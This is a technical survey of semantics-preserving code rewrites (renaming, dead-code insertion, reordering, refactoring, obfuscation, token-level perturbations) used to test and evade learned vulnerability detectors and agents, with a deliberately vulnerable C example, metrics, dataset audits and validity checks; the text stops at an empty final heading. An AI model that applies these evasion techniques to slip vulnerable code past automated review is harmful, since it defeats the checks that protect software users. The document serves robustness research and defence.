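# Semantics-Preserving Program Transformations Against Learned Code Analysis Models

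## Learned code analysis models and what it means to preserve a program's behaviour

A learned code analysis model is a machine-learning model that takes source code and outputs a judgement about it. Most of the research concerns whether the code contains a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use to crash a program, read its memory or take control of it. A model that judges this is called a learned detector. It may be a small network trained for the purpose or a general language model that answers a prompt. Some software teams use a detector to decide whether to accept new code. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (Sun, Oprea and Wong, 2026) describes automated pipelines in which new code joins a project only if the detector passes it, with no human review at that point.

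A semantics-preserving transformation rewrites source code without changing the program's observable behaviour on any input. Renaming a variable is the simplest example. Others include inserting code that never runs, reordering independent statements and moving a few lines into a new function. Any flaw in the program remains, but a model that detects flaws now receives different text and may return a different verdict. Attackers can use such rewrites to change the verdict, and ordinary editing can change it by accident.

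### From source code to a verdict

The detectors that researchers have attacked most often read code as a sequence of tokens. Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, describe four steps shared by the six models they study. A tokeniser splits the function into tokens, which are short strings such as a keyword, an operator or part of a name. An embedding step turns each token into numbers, using a learned vocabulary and the token's position. A transformer, a network whose layers repeatedly mix information between tokens, computes a final vector from those numbers. A prediction layer converts that vector into an estimated probability, between 0 and 1, that the function is vulnerable. The function is flagged if this probability exceeds a threshold, often 0.5. None of these steps runs the program. The model receives both a variable's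 name and a missing length check as token patterns, and it can learn only from training that the missing check matters and the name does not.

Earlier detectors used recurrent or convolutional networks and differed in how much code they processed at once. *Towards Making Deep Learning-based Vulnerability Detectors Robust* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2021) compared three detectors that classify whole functions with one that classifies program slices, which are small groups of statements related in meaning. One of the function-level detectors used an abstract syntax tree, which records how the parts of a program nest inside each other, such as an assignment inside a loop, instead of a flat token sequence.

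Graph networks use more of a program's structure. A control-flow graph links each statement to those that can execute next, and a data-flow graph links the place where a variable gets its value to the places that use it. The network passes information along these links, then makes one prediction for the whole function. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) tested three graph-based vulnerability detectors. Devign combines links for syntax, control flow, data flow and token order. ReVeal uses a similar encoder and corrects for the rarity of vulnerable examples. DeepDFA attaches summaries of data flow to the control-flow graph.

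A general language model may be used without any task-specific training. The prompt contains the function and a question, and the model answers in text. Sun and colleagues required a small structured reply with one of two labels, vulnerable or benign. *LLMxCPG* (2025) presents a hybrid approach in which a language model is guided by a code property graph, which merges the syntax tree with control and data flow.

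An agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps to do things like search files and run code. It can look beyond a single function and produce outputs other than labels. In the main setting of *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026), the agent receives a whole codebase and has to produce a proof-of-concept input that crashes the vulnerable version of the program but not the patched one. This test is much harder to pass by luck than a yes-or-no question.

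### Same behaviour, same verdict

The definition of "same behaviour" used here follows Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Jagged Frontier*. Write *P* for a program and *T* for a rewrite. *T* preserves semantics if, for every input *x*,

obs(*T*(*P*), *x*) = obs(*P*, *x*)

where obs covers the value the program returns or the exception it raises, its effects on the outside world (files written, messages sent), and whether it halts. If two rewrites each satisfy this, so does one applied after the other, which is why researchers can stack many small edits and still claim equivalence. Checking every input is out of the question for real software, so in practice they substitute weaker evidence such as a project's test suite.

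Li and colleagues list preserving behaviour and preserving a vulnerability as separate requirements, and there are good reasons to separate them, although they are closely related. The C language does not define what happens when a program writes past the end of a buffer, so "the same behaviour" has no settled meaning on the inputs that trigger such a flaw. The definition also leaves out running time, through which some programs leak secrets.

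Take a function that copies a message into a 64-byte buffer without checking the message's length. Renaming the buffer changes every line that mentions it and changes nothing about the flaw. Adding one check that rejects long messages barely alters the text and removes the flaw. Risse and Böhme turn this contrast into a pair of expectations. Let *g*(*c*) be the true label of code *c*, 1 for vulnerable and 0 for safe, and let *f*(*c*) be the detector's verdict. For a preserving edit *t*, *g*(*t*(*c*)) = *g*(*c*), so a correct verdict should stay as it was. For a patch *p*, *g*(*p*(*c*)) ≠ *g*(*c*), so the verdict should change with the label. (Their formal condition concerns only the label, which is looser than observable equivalence. One of their edits reorders a function's parameters, and that would break existing callers unless someone updated them too.)

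Without the second expectation, the first means little, because a detector that labels everything "vulnerable" is perfectly invariant. To test the second, Risse and Böhme built a dataset of vulnerable functions paired with their patched versions. Their six models, trained in the usual way, scored between 63.3% and 69.3% accuracy on the standard test set. On the pairs, where random guessing would score 50%, they averaged 43.4%. These models are old, but the difficulty is inherent in the task. In the large dataset from *Beyond the Diff* (Ouchebara and Dupont, 2026), a fixed function differs from its vulnerable version by a median of two statements. A detector has to respond to a change that small while ignoring a renaming that may affect twenty statements.

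Current agents fail to meet the first expectation even when nobody is trying to fool them. Zhu and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on neighbouring commits (saved versions) of the same projects that contained the same vulnerability. In one networking library, a developer had moved a copy-and-transmit step into a helper function. The agent found the vulnerability in the version before this change, but in the version after it, the agent followed a false lead until its budget ran out. A single changed result is weak evidence, because agents vary from run to run on identical input. Mahmud and colleagues therefore ran each agent 20 times on the original repository and once on each of 20 rewritten variants, then compared success rates. Their agents were repairing bugs rather than looking for vulnerabilities, but any study of agents has to account for this variation.

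### What the attacker wants and what the attacker can see

The attacker usually has vulnerable code that a detector flags and wants the detector to label it safe, which would be a false negative. Li and colleagues also consider the reverse, in which the detector flags harmless code; enough false alarms would overwhelm the people who review them. For practical reasons, Li and colleagues say the attacker should not obfuscate the code, since users tend to distrust code they cannot read.

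Zhu and colleagues have the code's owner, rather than the attacker, apply the transformations, to slow down an attacking agent that searches for flaws to exploit. They measure the same kind of effect, but here the model's failure is good for the defender rather than bad.

An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input would shift the output. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the outputs. Sun and colleagues studied black-box attacks by transfer, in which the attacker tunes an edit on an openly available model and then uses it unchanged against the closed one. They also describe an intermediate case, where the weights are public but tuning takes more computation than most attackers have. For a model with 32 billion parameters, tuning took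 about 20 hours on a single high-end processor for each type of edit, so they used transfer there too. Mahmud and colleagues picked edits at random, without looking at the model's responses, and treated the resulting damage as a lower bound on what a directed search could do.

*SoK* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists poisoning as a training-time threat. Unlike in evasion, which happens at test time, the attacker plants examples in the training data so that the model learns to miss certain vulnerabilities. Edits similar to those used for evasion can then serve as the trigger.

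### Measures, and what they divide by

Four counts underlie nearly every number in this field. True positives (TP) are vulnerable samples that the detector flags, and false negatives (FN) are the ones it misses. False positives (FP) are safe samples that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are safe samples that it leaves alone. From these come

- clean recall = TP / (TP + FN), measured before any transformation;
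- false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN);
- attack success rate = verdicts the attack changes / verdicts that were correct before it.

Plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, is close to useless on realistic data because most code is safe. In the merged benchmark that Zhang and Chen released, 97.04% of functions are labelled "non-vulnerable", so a detector that always answers "safe" is 97.04% accurate. Their best detector, a fine-tuned CodeT5, reached 96.25% accuracy while finding 39.66% of the vulnerable functions.

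Small false-positive rates hurt for the same reason. Suppose 300 of 10,000 functions are vulnerable, and a detector has 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. It raises 240 correct alarms and 485 false ones. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) proposed first capping the false-positive rate at a strict limit, such as 0.5%, then measuring how many vulnerabilities the detector misses. Robustness studies also need to control the false-positive rate, because an edit can push verdicts in either direction. *LLMxCPG* reports that, on one dataset, transformations lowered precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and raised recall, so someone looking only at recall would conclude that the edits had helped.

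Attack success rate depends heavily on its denominator. If a detector flags 40 of 100 vulnerable functions and an attack hides 30 of those, the attack succeeds on 75% of the functions initially detected, while recall falls by 30 percentage points. Sun and colleagues use the first measure and count only functions that the detector initially flagged, because an attack doesn't need to hide functions the detector already misses. They also count a malformed reply as a failed attack, which makes their estimates more conservative. For agents, the comparable measure is the success rate over repeated runs, before and after the rewrite.

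### The datasets and their labels

Five datasets recur throughout the literature. The table's hand-checked column, compiled by Ding and colleagues, gives the share of sampled "vulnerable" labels that human reviewers judged correct. The last two columns come from Zhang and Chen's audit.

| Dataset | Contents | Correct by hand check | Confirmed by execution | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulDeePecker | 61,600 C/C++ samples, 17,700 vulnerable; partly synthetic | – | – | – |
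| Devign (part of the CodeXGLUE benchmark) | 26,400 C functions from two projects, 45.6% labelled vulnerable | 24% | – | – |
| BigVul | 10,900 C/C++ functions labelled vulnerable, flaws up to 2019 | 25% | 40.48% | 43.39% |
| DiverseVul | 18,945 C/C++ functions labelled vulnerable | 60% | 55.74% | 10.57% |
| PrimeVul | 6,968 C/C++ functions labelled vulnerable, 228,800 benign | 86–92% | 92.22% | 1.45% |

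Most of the errors arise because dataset builders take a publicly catalogued vulnerability, find the commit that fixed it, and label every function the commit changed as vulnerable in its old form. But commits do several things at once. Zhang and Chen give an example from the compression library zstd, where a single fix changed four functions and BigVul labels all four vulnerable. They ran the code and found that only one wrote past the end of a buffer. The fix had just added debugging messages to the other three. *DiverseVul* (2023) reports a hand check in which 18% of the sampled labels belonged to functions with irrelevant changes, 12% to functions changed only for consistency with the fix, and 10% to flaws spread over several functions. PrimeVul gets its better figures by keeping a function only if no other function changed in its commit, or if the vulnerability's public description identifies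 it. This rule also excludes many true vulnerabilities.

Risse and Böhme had to remove duplicates from the VulDeePecker dataset, along with tokens that revealed the label, such as the word "bad" in a comment above a vulnerable function.

Zhang and Chen's audit is the largest so far. An agent rebuilt historical versions of the software, searched for inputs that would trigger each of 35,849 supposed vulnerabilities, and compared the old code with the fixed code. It left about 22% of the cases undecided. Two authors reviewed a sample of 581 cases without seeing the agent's decisions, and their reviews supported at least 90% of those decisions in every group. However, the agent agreed with an independent human audit on only 71 of 92 BigVul functions, and two human audits agreed with each other about as often. Judgements of Devign's labels also vary widely. Ding and colleagues accepted 24% of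 50 sampled labels, while Risse and Böhme accepted 68% of 100. Part of the difference is probably due to different standards, since Ding and colleagues did not count a function as vulnerable when the flaw was spread across several functions.

Duplicates are the other big problem. Ouchebara and Dupont found that when they split their own C/C++ data at random, 57% of the vulnerable test functions had a near-copy in the training set, and for 50% that copy was the function's own fixed version. A model can do well on such a test by memorising. In 2024, Ding and colleagues found that the code model StarCoder2 had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 68.26% on BigVul but 3.09% on PrimeVul, a cleaner dataset.

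Wrong labels can make a robustness study count a correction as a successful attack. This happens when a function labelled "vulnerable" is actually safe and an edit changes the detector's verdict from "vulnerable" to "safe". Sun and colleagues adopted PrimeVul's protocols to get clean labels, but 2,000 of their 5,000 test functions come from BigVul and DiverseVul. Risse and Böhme expect comparisons between transformed and untransformed code to remain valid despite label errors, since both sets contain the same errors. That is reasonable for the direction of a drop but less convincing for its exact size, because verdicts on mislabelled functions may flip most easily.

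## The four kinds of transformation and what each changes for a model

A tool that rewrites code usually starts by searching for a pattern, such as two neighbouring assignments or a `for` loop. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026) treats each match as only a candidate, because code with the same form can differ in what its names refer to, in its types and in which statements depend on each other. So the tool also has to check a precondition, which is a condition under which the rewrite preserves the program's behaviour. Renaming, dead-code insertion, reordering and refactoring have different preconditions and change different parts of a model's input.

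The C function below is the example for all four kinds of transformation. A caller passes text and its length `n`, and the loop copies the text and the zero byte that ends every C string.

```c
int save_tag(const char *src, int n)
{
    char buf[16];
    int i, sum = 0;
    if (n > 16) return -1;
    for (i = 0; i <= n; i++) {
        buf[i] = src[i];
        sum += src[i];
    }
    return put_tag(buf, sum);
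}
```

A text of 15 characters plus its zero byte fills the buffer exactly. A text of 16 characters still passes the check, and the loop then writes a seventeenth byte, just past the end of `buf`. Changing the check to `n > 15` would fix the flaw. The function has 76 tokens as a C compiler counts them, though a model's tokeniser may split some names into several pieces.

### Renaming

After a renaming, every use of a name must still refer to the same declaration. *Language-Parametric Reference Synthesis (Extended)* (2025) calls this name-binding preservation. A tool can check it from the program's declarations and scopes, without tracking how values move through the code.

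```c
int save_tag(const char *src, int n)
{
    char label[16];
    int k, total = 0;
    if (n > 16) return -1;
    for (k = 0; k <= n; k++) {
        label[k] = src[k];
        total += src[k];
    }
    return put_tag(label, total);
}
```

Renaming changes 13 of the 76 tokens. The syntax tree keeps its shape but has new labels on some leaves, and the control-flow and data-flow links don't change. A graph network's output can still change if its nodes carry the text of the statements. Losing the original names may also affect a model trained on ordinary code, where `buf` tends to appear near copying. *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of replacing `isAdmin`, a variable name that hints at the variable's purpose, with a meaningless name.

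The typical mistake is name capture. Suppose the check compared `n` with a global variable `max_tag` instead of the number 16, and a tool renamed the counter `i` to `max_tag`. The function would still compile, but the check would read the local counter, which has no value yet. *On Preserving the Behavior in Software Refactoring* (2021), a survey of the field, describes refactoring tools that attached names to the wrong declaration because their preconditions for renaming were too weak, and others with preconditions so strict that they blocked harmless renamings.

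How much checking a renaming needs depends on the setting. Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, used only renaming and unused declarations, on the grounds that both are safe without semantic analysis. That is reasonable for local variables in Java and C#. Mahmud and colleagues rewrote entire Python repositories and needed a long list of exclusions. Their renamer skips parameters, loop variables, imported names, and variables that are assigned more than once, used as arguments or indexed. Under those rules, a Python version of `save_tag` would keep all its names. "Renaming" can therefore mean replacing anything from a few names to nearly all of them, depending on the study.

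### Inserting dead code

Dead code either never runs or computes something that nothing else uses. The version below has one line of each sort.

```c
int save_tag(const char *src, int n)
{
    char buf[16];
    int i, sum = 0;
    int spare = 0;
    if (n > 16) return -1;
    for (i = 0; i <= n; i++) {
        buf[i] = src[i];
        sum += src[i];
    }
    if (0) { sum = -sum; }
    return put_tag(buf, sum);
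}
```

All 76 original tokens keep their order, but the 16 new tokens among them push most of them later in the sequence. The syntax tree gains two subtrees. The effect on the control-flow and data-flow graphs depends on the software that builds them. An optimising compiler would delete both additions before building the graphs. A simpler parser would keep them, so the control-flow graph would contain a branch that the program never takes. The data-flow graph would gain a link from that branch to the final `return`, though no value ever travels along it.

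Comments are an extreme case. A compiler discards them, so editing them doesn't change a graph built from its output, but a model that reads the raw text receives every word.

The check in `save_tag` has no braces, so if a tool inserts a statement directly after `if (n > 16)`, that statement becomes the body of the `if`, and `return -1` runs for every input. Insertions can change a Python program's behavior in subtler ways, because the program can inspect itself. A function can list its own local variables, including any that are never read. Some frameworks examine the methods of a class, so even a method that is never called can affect behavior. Mahmud and colleagues skip any place where they find such self-inspection.

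Removing `if (0)` takes little analysis. An opaque predicate is harder to remove because it is a condition whose value the author knows but an analyser has trouble working out. One example is a test of whether the product of two consecutive whole numbers is odd. The product is always even, so the branch is dead, but a tool has to apply some arithmetic to establish that.

Dead code can also mislead agents' searches, since agents navigate a repository by searching for words. Two of the 14 transformations in Mahmud and colleagues take method names or strings from the description of the bug that the agent is supposed to fix, and plant dead code containing those words elsewhere in the repository. The agent's search then returns the planted code along with the relevant code.

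### Reordering statements

Two neighbouring statements can trade places if neither one changes anything that the other uses. Write R(*s*) for the memory that a statement *s* reads and W(*s*) for the memory it writes. The condition for *s*₁ and *s*₂ is

W(*s*₁) ∩ (R(*s*₂) ∪ W(*s*₂)) = ∅ and R(*s*₁) ∩ W(*s*₂) = ∅.

The two statements must also not control whether each other runs, and they must not both have effects whose order is visible outside the program, such as printing. In `save_tag`, the two declaration lines can swap places, and so can the two statements inside the loop.

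```c
int save_tag(const char *src, int n)
{
    int i, sum = 0;
    char buf[16];
    if (n > 16) return -1;
    for (i = 0; i <= n; i++) {
        sum += src[i];
        buf[i] = src[i];
    }
    return put_tag(buf, sum);
}
```

This rewrite keeps the same 76 tokens but changes their order. A model that only counted tokens would get identical input, but a transformer also encodes each token's position. The syntax tree has the same nodes with some neighbours swapped, and the control-flow graph has the same shape with some steps in a different order. The data-flow graph is unchanged, so a detector that used only that graph should give the same output.

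The requirement about which statement decides what runs is easy to forget. The length check and the loop both read `n`, and neither writes anything the other reads, so the formula alone would allow them to be swapped. But with the check below the loop, the function would copy a text of any length before testing whether it fits, so the overflow could be any size instead of one byte.

Pointers cause a different problem. The statements `*p = 1;` and `*q = 2;` are independent unless `p` and `q` hold the same address, in which case whichever runs last determines the value. A tool has to prove that the addresses differ before reordering the statements, and this can be very hard for pointers that come from elsewhere in a program. Yefet and colleagues left reordering out of their attack because it needs this deeper analysis.

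The flaw complicates the example. While `i` is at most 15, `buf[i]` is separate from every other variable and the two loop statements are independent. When `i` reaches 16, the program writes to `buf[16]`, which is whatever lies next in memory, possibly `sum`. The order of the two statements might then affect the result. The order of the declarations might too, because it can influence where the compiler places each variable.

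Reordering also applies to units smaller and larger than statements. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* lists swapping the two sides of an addition and permuting the cases of a `switch`. In Python, swapping the sides of a `+` can change the result, because `+` also joins strings and `"ab" + "cd"` differs from `"cd" + "ab"`. Mahmud and colleagues swap them only when type inference shows that both sides have types for which order doesn't matter.

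### Refactoring: loop forms and helper functions

Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does. Changing one form of loop into another is about the smallest example. To turn a `for` loop into a `while` loop, a tool moves the initialisation in front of the loop and the update to the end of the loop's body. This breaks if the body contains a `continue` statement, which skips the rest of the body and starts the next round. The `while` version then misses the update, which the `for` loop would still perform, and may never end.

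Converting `while` to `for` can be safer than the reverse. *NatGVD* (2025), an attack on graph-based detectors for C and C++, does this by leaving the first and third slots of the `for` empty, so no code has to move. It works on the syntax tree from the Clang compiler and filters out places where a rewrite would be unsafe.

The next version goes further by moving the copying into a helper function, and it also changes the loop form.

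```c
static int copy_sum(char *dst, const char *src, int n)
{
    int i = 0, sum = 0;
    while (i <= n) {
        dst[i] = src[i];
        sum += src[i];
        i++;
    }
    return sum;
}

int save_tag(const char *src, int n)
{
    char buf[16];
    if (n > 16) return -1;
    int sum = copy_sum(buf, src, n);
    return put_tag(buf, sum);
}
```

This extraction changes all four representations. It adds new tokens, produces two syntax trees instead of one, removes the loop from the control-flow graph of `save_tag`, and routes the data flow from `src` to the buffer through a call. The more serious change for a detector that reads one function at a time is that the write is now in the helper while the buffer size is in `save_tag`, so neither function alone shows that anything is wrong. An agent could open both functions, but it would have to connect them. In the study by Zhu and colleagues,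 the networking-library change that misled an agent was a similar extraction that left two related calls in separate files.

Extraction has several preconditions. *Towards Generic Refactoring* requires that the helper's name be neither declared nor already in use in the surrounding scope. The caller must also receive the new value of any variable that the moved code changes. If `copy_sum` took `sum` as an ordinary parameter and returned nothing, it would update a private copy, and `save_tag` would pass zero to `put_tag`. Evaluation order also matters. If the loop's limit were a call such as `length(src)`, the original loop would make that call at every step, but a helper that takes the limit as a parameter would receive a value computed once. The two versions agree only if the call has no side effects and nothing in the loop can change its result.

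An extraction can even fix the flaw by accident. Many programmers would write the check as `n > sizeof buf`, so that it matches the buffer's declared size. If a tool moved that check into the helper, where the buffer is only a pointer called `dst`, `sizeof dst` would give the size of the pointer, which is 8 bytes on most current machines. The function would then reject every text longer than eight characters, which would remove the overflow, and tests that used only short tags would still pass.

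Even mature tools make refactoring mistakes. In a case from *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026), the Eclipse development environment moved a method into a subclass, and the result compiled without errors. But the program's output changed from 10 to 20 because a call inside the moved method now invoked a different method.

### What the catalogues contain

Researchers have favoured the rewrites whose preconditions are easiest to check. *Auto-SPT* (2025) tabulates eleven earlier studies, of which ten rename variables, three swap statements and one unrolls loops. Four larger catalogues give a better idea of the range of transformations.

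| Catalogue | Languages | Contents | Who or what applies the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risse and Böhme: 11 | C, C++ | 5 insertions, 2 renamings, 2 reorderings, 1 removal, 1 random choice among the others | Fixed rules |
| Mahmud and colleagues: 14 | Python | 9 rewrites of existing code, 5 insertions of inert code | Fixed rules, at random places in a repository |
| Li, Li and colleagues: 19 | C, C++, Python, Solidity | 8 for layout, 8 for data flow, 3 for control flow | GPT-4o, following written instructions |
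| Zhu and colleagues: 48, of which 21 tested | C, C++ | 25 for structure, 15 for robustness, 8 for performance | A coding agent, following an instruction and an example |

The totals are a poor guide to how much each catalogue changes. Four of Risse and Böhme's 11 transformations change only comments or white space. One of their "reorderings" changes the order of a function's parameters, and the other moves the function's body into a separate function, which is really an extraction. They also tested naturalness using cross-entropy (a measure of how predictable the text is) and found that their edits did not make the code less natural. Mahmud and colleagues did not always aim for naturalness. Some of their 14 transformations, such as swapping the two branches of an `if`, imitate routine refactoring, and others, such as putting `not not` in front of a condition, are meant to stress the agent.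 None of the 14 reorders whole statements.

The 19 techniques of Li, Li and colleagues come from obfuscation, the practice of making code hard to understand while keeping its function. Layout techniques change names, comments, formatting and the choice of language construct, and in two cases bring in a second language, such as assembly. Data-flow techniques change how the program stores and reaches its values, for instance by splitting an array into separate variables or replacing a constant with an expression that computes it. Control-flow techniques disguise the order of execution. One of them, flattening, would turn the loop in `save_tag` into this:

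```c
int state = 1;
while (state != 0) {
    switch (state) {
    case 1: i = 0; state = 2; break;
    case 2: state = (i <= n) ? 3 : 0; break;
    case 3: buf[i] = src[i]; sum += src[i]; i++; state = 2; break;
    }
}
```

The statements that copy and add are unchanged, but the control-flow graph is now a central node linked to three others, and the order of the steps depends on the value of `state`. A reader has to trace that value to see that cases 2 and 3 form a loop. Virtualisation goes further, replacing statements with instructions in an invented language and adding a small interpreter to run them.

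GPT-4o produced all of these rewrites from a prompt that told it to keep the code working, but that instruction doesn't limit rewrites to cases where they are safe, as a precondition would. The study also applies some techniques together, such as `for`-to-`while`, `if`-to-`switch` and loop-to-recursion, so its results can't show the effect of each one alone.

### Mining transformations from commits

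Zhu and colleagues built their catalogue from CommitPackFT, a public collection of 702,062 commits with messages that read like instructions. They kept the C and C++ commits that changed at least ten lines and removed duplicates, which left 1,196 commits in C and 851 in C++.

A language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, then described each commit as up to three actions. Each description names an action, the code it applies to and its purpose, such as extracting duplicated cleanup statements into a helper to release resources in one place. The researchers gave the model 15 hand-written categories as examples and instructed it to ignore commits that only renamed things, added tests or added features. A second model converted the descriptions into vectors, and a clustering algorithm grouped nearby vectors. Finally, the researchers read samples from each cluster, discarded superficial edits and merged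 overlapping groups, which left 48 transformations. They tested the 21 most frequent, which cover 84% of the commits.

The researchers wrote each transformation as a short instruction with a before-and-after snippet. A coding agent looked for suitable places in a repository and wrote the new code itself, so applying the same instruction twice could produce different code. The researchers did not tell the agent where the vulnerability was. They then rebuilt the program, ran its tests and replayed the input known to trigger the flaw. If any of these checks failed, the agent tried again.

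Some of the 21 transformations are hard to reconcile with the definition of a semantics-preserving transformation. They include checking a return value, supplying a default for missing input, and locking shared data, which developers do to change how a program behaves in some situations. One transformation adds checks before memory operations. A correct check before the copying line in `save_tag` would remove the vulnerability, and only the replay would detect the change. These edits preserve only the test results and the presence of one known flaw. The authors acknowledge this and list stronger guarantees as future work.

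### Reach and reversibility

The rules in Mahmud and colleagues act on one expression, statement or block at a time. A variant combines three kinds of edit and targets a median of about 7% of a repository's lines, not counting the lines the edits insert. A single transformation from Zhu and colleagues can change far more code. Extracting shared logic changed a median of 1,878 lines in 6 files, and a renaming that introduces aliases changed 7,215 lines in about 100 files, while changing the layout of data structures took 154 lines in two or three files. The size of "one transformation" therefore varies across studies, although Zhu and colleagues found that the size of an edit poorly predicted how much it lowered an agent's performance.

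Reversibility has at least two meanings, which the literature conflates. Li, Li and colleagues rate changing `for` to `while` as trivial to undo and renaming as one-way, since nothing in the new code records the old names. Zhu and colleagues describe renaming as easy to neutralise. Both are right. An analyst can't recover `buf` from a random string but doesn't need to, because any sensible new name will do. Dead code can likewise be removed without knowing who added it or why. Flattened control flow takes more work to undo because someone has to reconstruct the loop, but its unusual shape shows that there is something to reconstruct.

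Ordinary refactoring gives no such signal. A helper function looks the same whether a developer wrote it for good reasons or an agent extracted it. There is also no standard form to return to, because developers both extract and inline helpers, and move calculations both into and out of loops. Applying the opposite refactoring may not restore the original either. *Diagnosing Refactoring Dangers* (2024) gives the example of inlining a method and then extracting one, which may produce a different program text because there are many ways to extract.

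An agent can also undo an edit by simply restoring the old version of the file. When Mahmud and colleagues planted too many decoys in a repository, their agents often noticed and used version control to reset the repository, so the researchers capped the number of files that could contain decoys. Editing a file also updates its modification time, which an agent could have used to identify the altered files, so Zhu and colleagues restored the original times.

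## Token-level perturbations, working programs and how validity is checked

The transformations described so far all start from source code. An attacker with a model's weights can also start from the model's numerical input and search for changes that flip the prediction. Gradients make this search fast, but the modified input may not correspond to any program.

### From numbers back to code

Write *e* for the sequence of vectors that a transformer's embedding step produces from the code's tokens. One kind of token-level perturbation adds a small change *δ* and solves

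minimise *p*(vulnerable | *e* + *δ*), subject to ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*,

where *p* is the model's estimated probability and *ε* limits the size of the change. The model has one vector for each token in its vocabulary, and *e* + *δ* almost always falls somewhere between them. No source file produces that input. Someone who submits code to a detector couldn't deliver it anyway, because the detector does its own tokenising.

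The attacker can instead swap whole tokens, or round each changed vector to the nearest real token. This produces text, but not necessarily a working program. The earlier example `save_tag`, which copies text into a 16-byte buffer, uses the name `buf` in the declaration, the copying line and the call to `put_tag`. Replacing `buf` with the keyword `while` in the copying line breaks the grammar. Replacing only that occurrence with `label` satisfies the grammar, but the compiler rejects the program because `label` was never declared.

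Other swaps produce a working program that behaves differently. For example, changing the `16` in the length check to `15` fixes the overflow. If the detector then classifies the program as safe, that verdict is correct, but a study that counts only flipped verdicts records it as a successful attack.

Even when a token swap doesn't break the program, the model may receive different tokens once the program is saved as text, because the tokeniser can split the new text at different points from those the search assumed.

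A search for a realizable edit has the same goal but a different set of options:

minimise *p*(vulnerable | *t*(*c*)), over all *t* in *A*(*c*),

where *c* is the code and *A*(*c*) contains only the edits whose preconditions hold for it. Renaming `buf` then means changing all three occurrences at once, to a name that C allows and that nothing else in scope uses. This makes the search harder, since a single choice changes the model's input in several places, and a name that helps in one place may hurt in another.

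Sun and colleagues restricted their search for strings so that new variable names could contain only letters, digits and underscores, and text placed in a comment could not include the characters that close the comment. When they appended an optimised string to a function without these constraints, the function no longer compiled.

Token-level attacks measure how sensitive a network is to changes in its input. That can help to diagnose a model, but it doesn't show that anyone could get vulnerable code past it. A model could also withstand every perturbation in the small region that *ε* allows and still fail on the renaming of `save_tag` shown earlier, which changed 13 tokens and may have produced vectors far outside that region. A successful realizable attack is direct evidence of a weakness if the edit is valid, but a failed one shows only that this particular search found nothing.

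### The ladder of checks

Researchers check validity in several ways, which differ in how much effort they take and what they can detect. Each misses some invalid edits, as these changes to `save_tag` show.

| Check | What it establishes | An invalid edit that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | The text follows the language's grammar | Rename `buf` in its declaration only |
| Compiling | Names and types also fit together | Write `sum = src[i]` instead of `sum += src[i]` |
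| Running the tests | Results match on the tested inputs | Change the length check to `n > 15`, if no test uses a 16-character text |
| Replaying a proof-of-concept input, plus the tests | A known input also still triggers the flaw | Return -2 instead of -1 for texts that are too long, if no test covers them |
| Proving equivalence | Results match on every input for which C defines the original's behaviour | Change the length check to `n > 15` |

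Parsing is often the only check available, because most vulnerability datasets contain single functions without the headers and type definitions they need. Sun and colleagues used Tree-sitter, a parser that marks errors and continues parsing. Many of the original functions had errors from missing context, so a variant passed if it had no more errors than the original. About 98% of renamed functions passed, as did every function with an added comment or preprocessor line.

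For the compiler check, Sun and colleagues used 1,434 vulnerable functions that compile with only standard headers and that CodeAstra, one of their detectors, had flagged correctly. All still compiled after comments, preprocessor lines or dead branches were inserted, and 1,303 (90.9%) still compiled after renaming. The 131 failures involved names that the standard headers declare, such as `size_t` and `malloc`. A parser tends to miss this kind of error because it doesn't look up what a name refers to.

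The compiler check was fairly lenient. Sun and colleagues ran the compiler in a mode that checks syntax and types without building anything, and they turned off the warning about undeclared functions, so a call to a nonexistent function could pass. They don't claim that the variants behave the same at runtime, because they had no environment to run them in. The lack of runtime testing hardly matters for comments, which the compiler discards, but it matters more for renamings.

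Transformations can be checked with tests when a whole project is available. Mahmud and colleagues applied each of their 14 transformations at every suitable place in three Python projects, then compared the result of each test before and after. The projects were SymPy, for symbolic mathematics (12,994 tests), sqlfluff, which checks database queries (10,060), and xarray, for labelled arrays (19,917). No test changed its outcome under any transformation. They note that this evidence is limited by the tests' coverage and does not prove equivalence.

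They did not rerun the tests on every variant they gave to an agent, relying on the rule that semantics-preserving edits can be stacked. But their tests applied only one transformation at a time, to otherwise unmodified code. They therefore assume that an edit is still safe after another edit has changed the same lines, and that it is safe in projects outside the three they tested. This seems reasonable for rules this simple, though a few spot checks on finished variants would have taken little work compared with the agent runs.

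A program can parse, compile and pass ordinary tests even if a transformation has removed its vulnerability. Zhu and colleagues used the replay step to check that the vulnerability was still there, and they repeated it after each transformation when they combined several. *AgentXploit* (2026), a study of automated attacks on AI agents, describes a similar entry test. Each rewritten repository had to start, pass a brief check of its basic functions and give the original outcome when the researchers ran a known exploit against it.

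Replaying a crashing input checks only that input and one flaw. It can also reject a valid edit. If the input causes a crash only under an exact memory layout, an edit that harmlessly changes the layout may stop the crash even though the flaw remains.

A proof of equivalence would cover all inputs, but no algorithm can determine whether two programs are equivalent for every possible pair. Suppose such an algorithm existed. Given any program *M* and input *w*, let program *A* print 0 and stop, and let program *B* run *M* on *w*, discard the output, then print 0 and stop. *A* and *B* are equivalent exactly when *M* halts on *w*. The algorithm could therefore determine whether any program halts on any input, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

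Equivalence can still be proved for particular pairs of programs, sometimes easily. If a compiler turns both versions into identical machine code, they behave identically under that compiler and those settings. Renaming a local variable or editing a comment usually passes this test. A proof can also show that a transformation rule preserves behavior whenever its precondition holds. A tool then only has to check the precondition each time it applies the rule.

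### How published transformations fare

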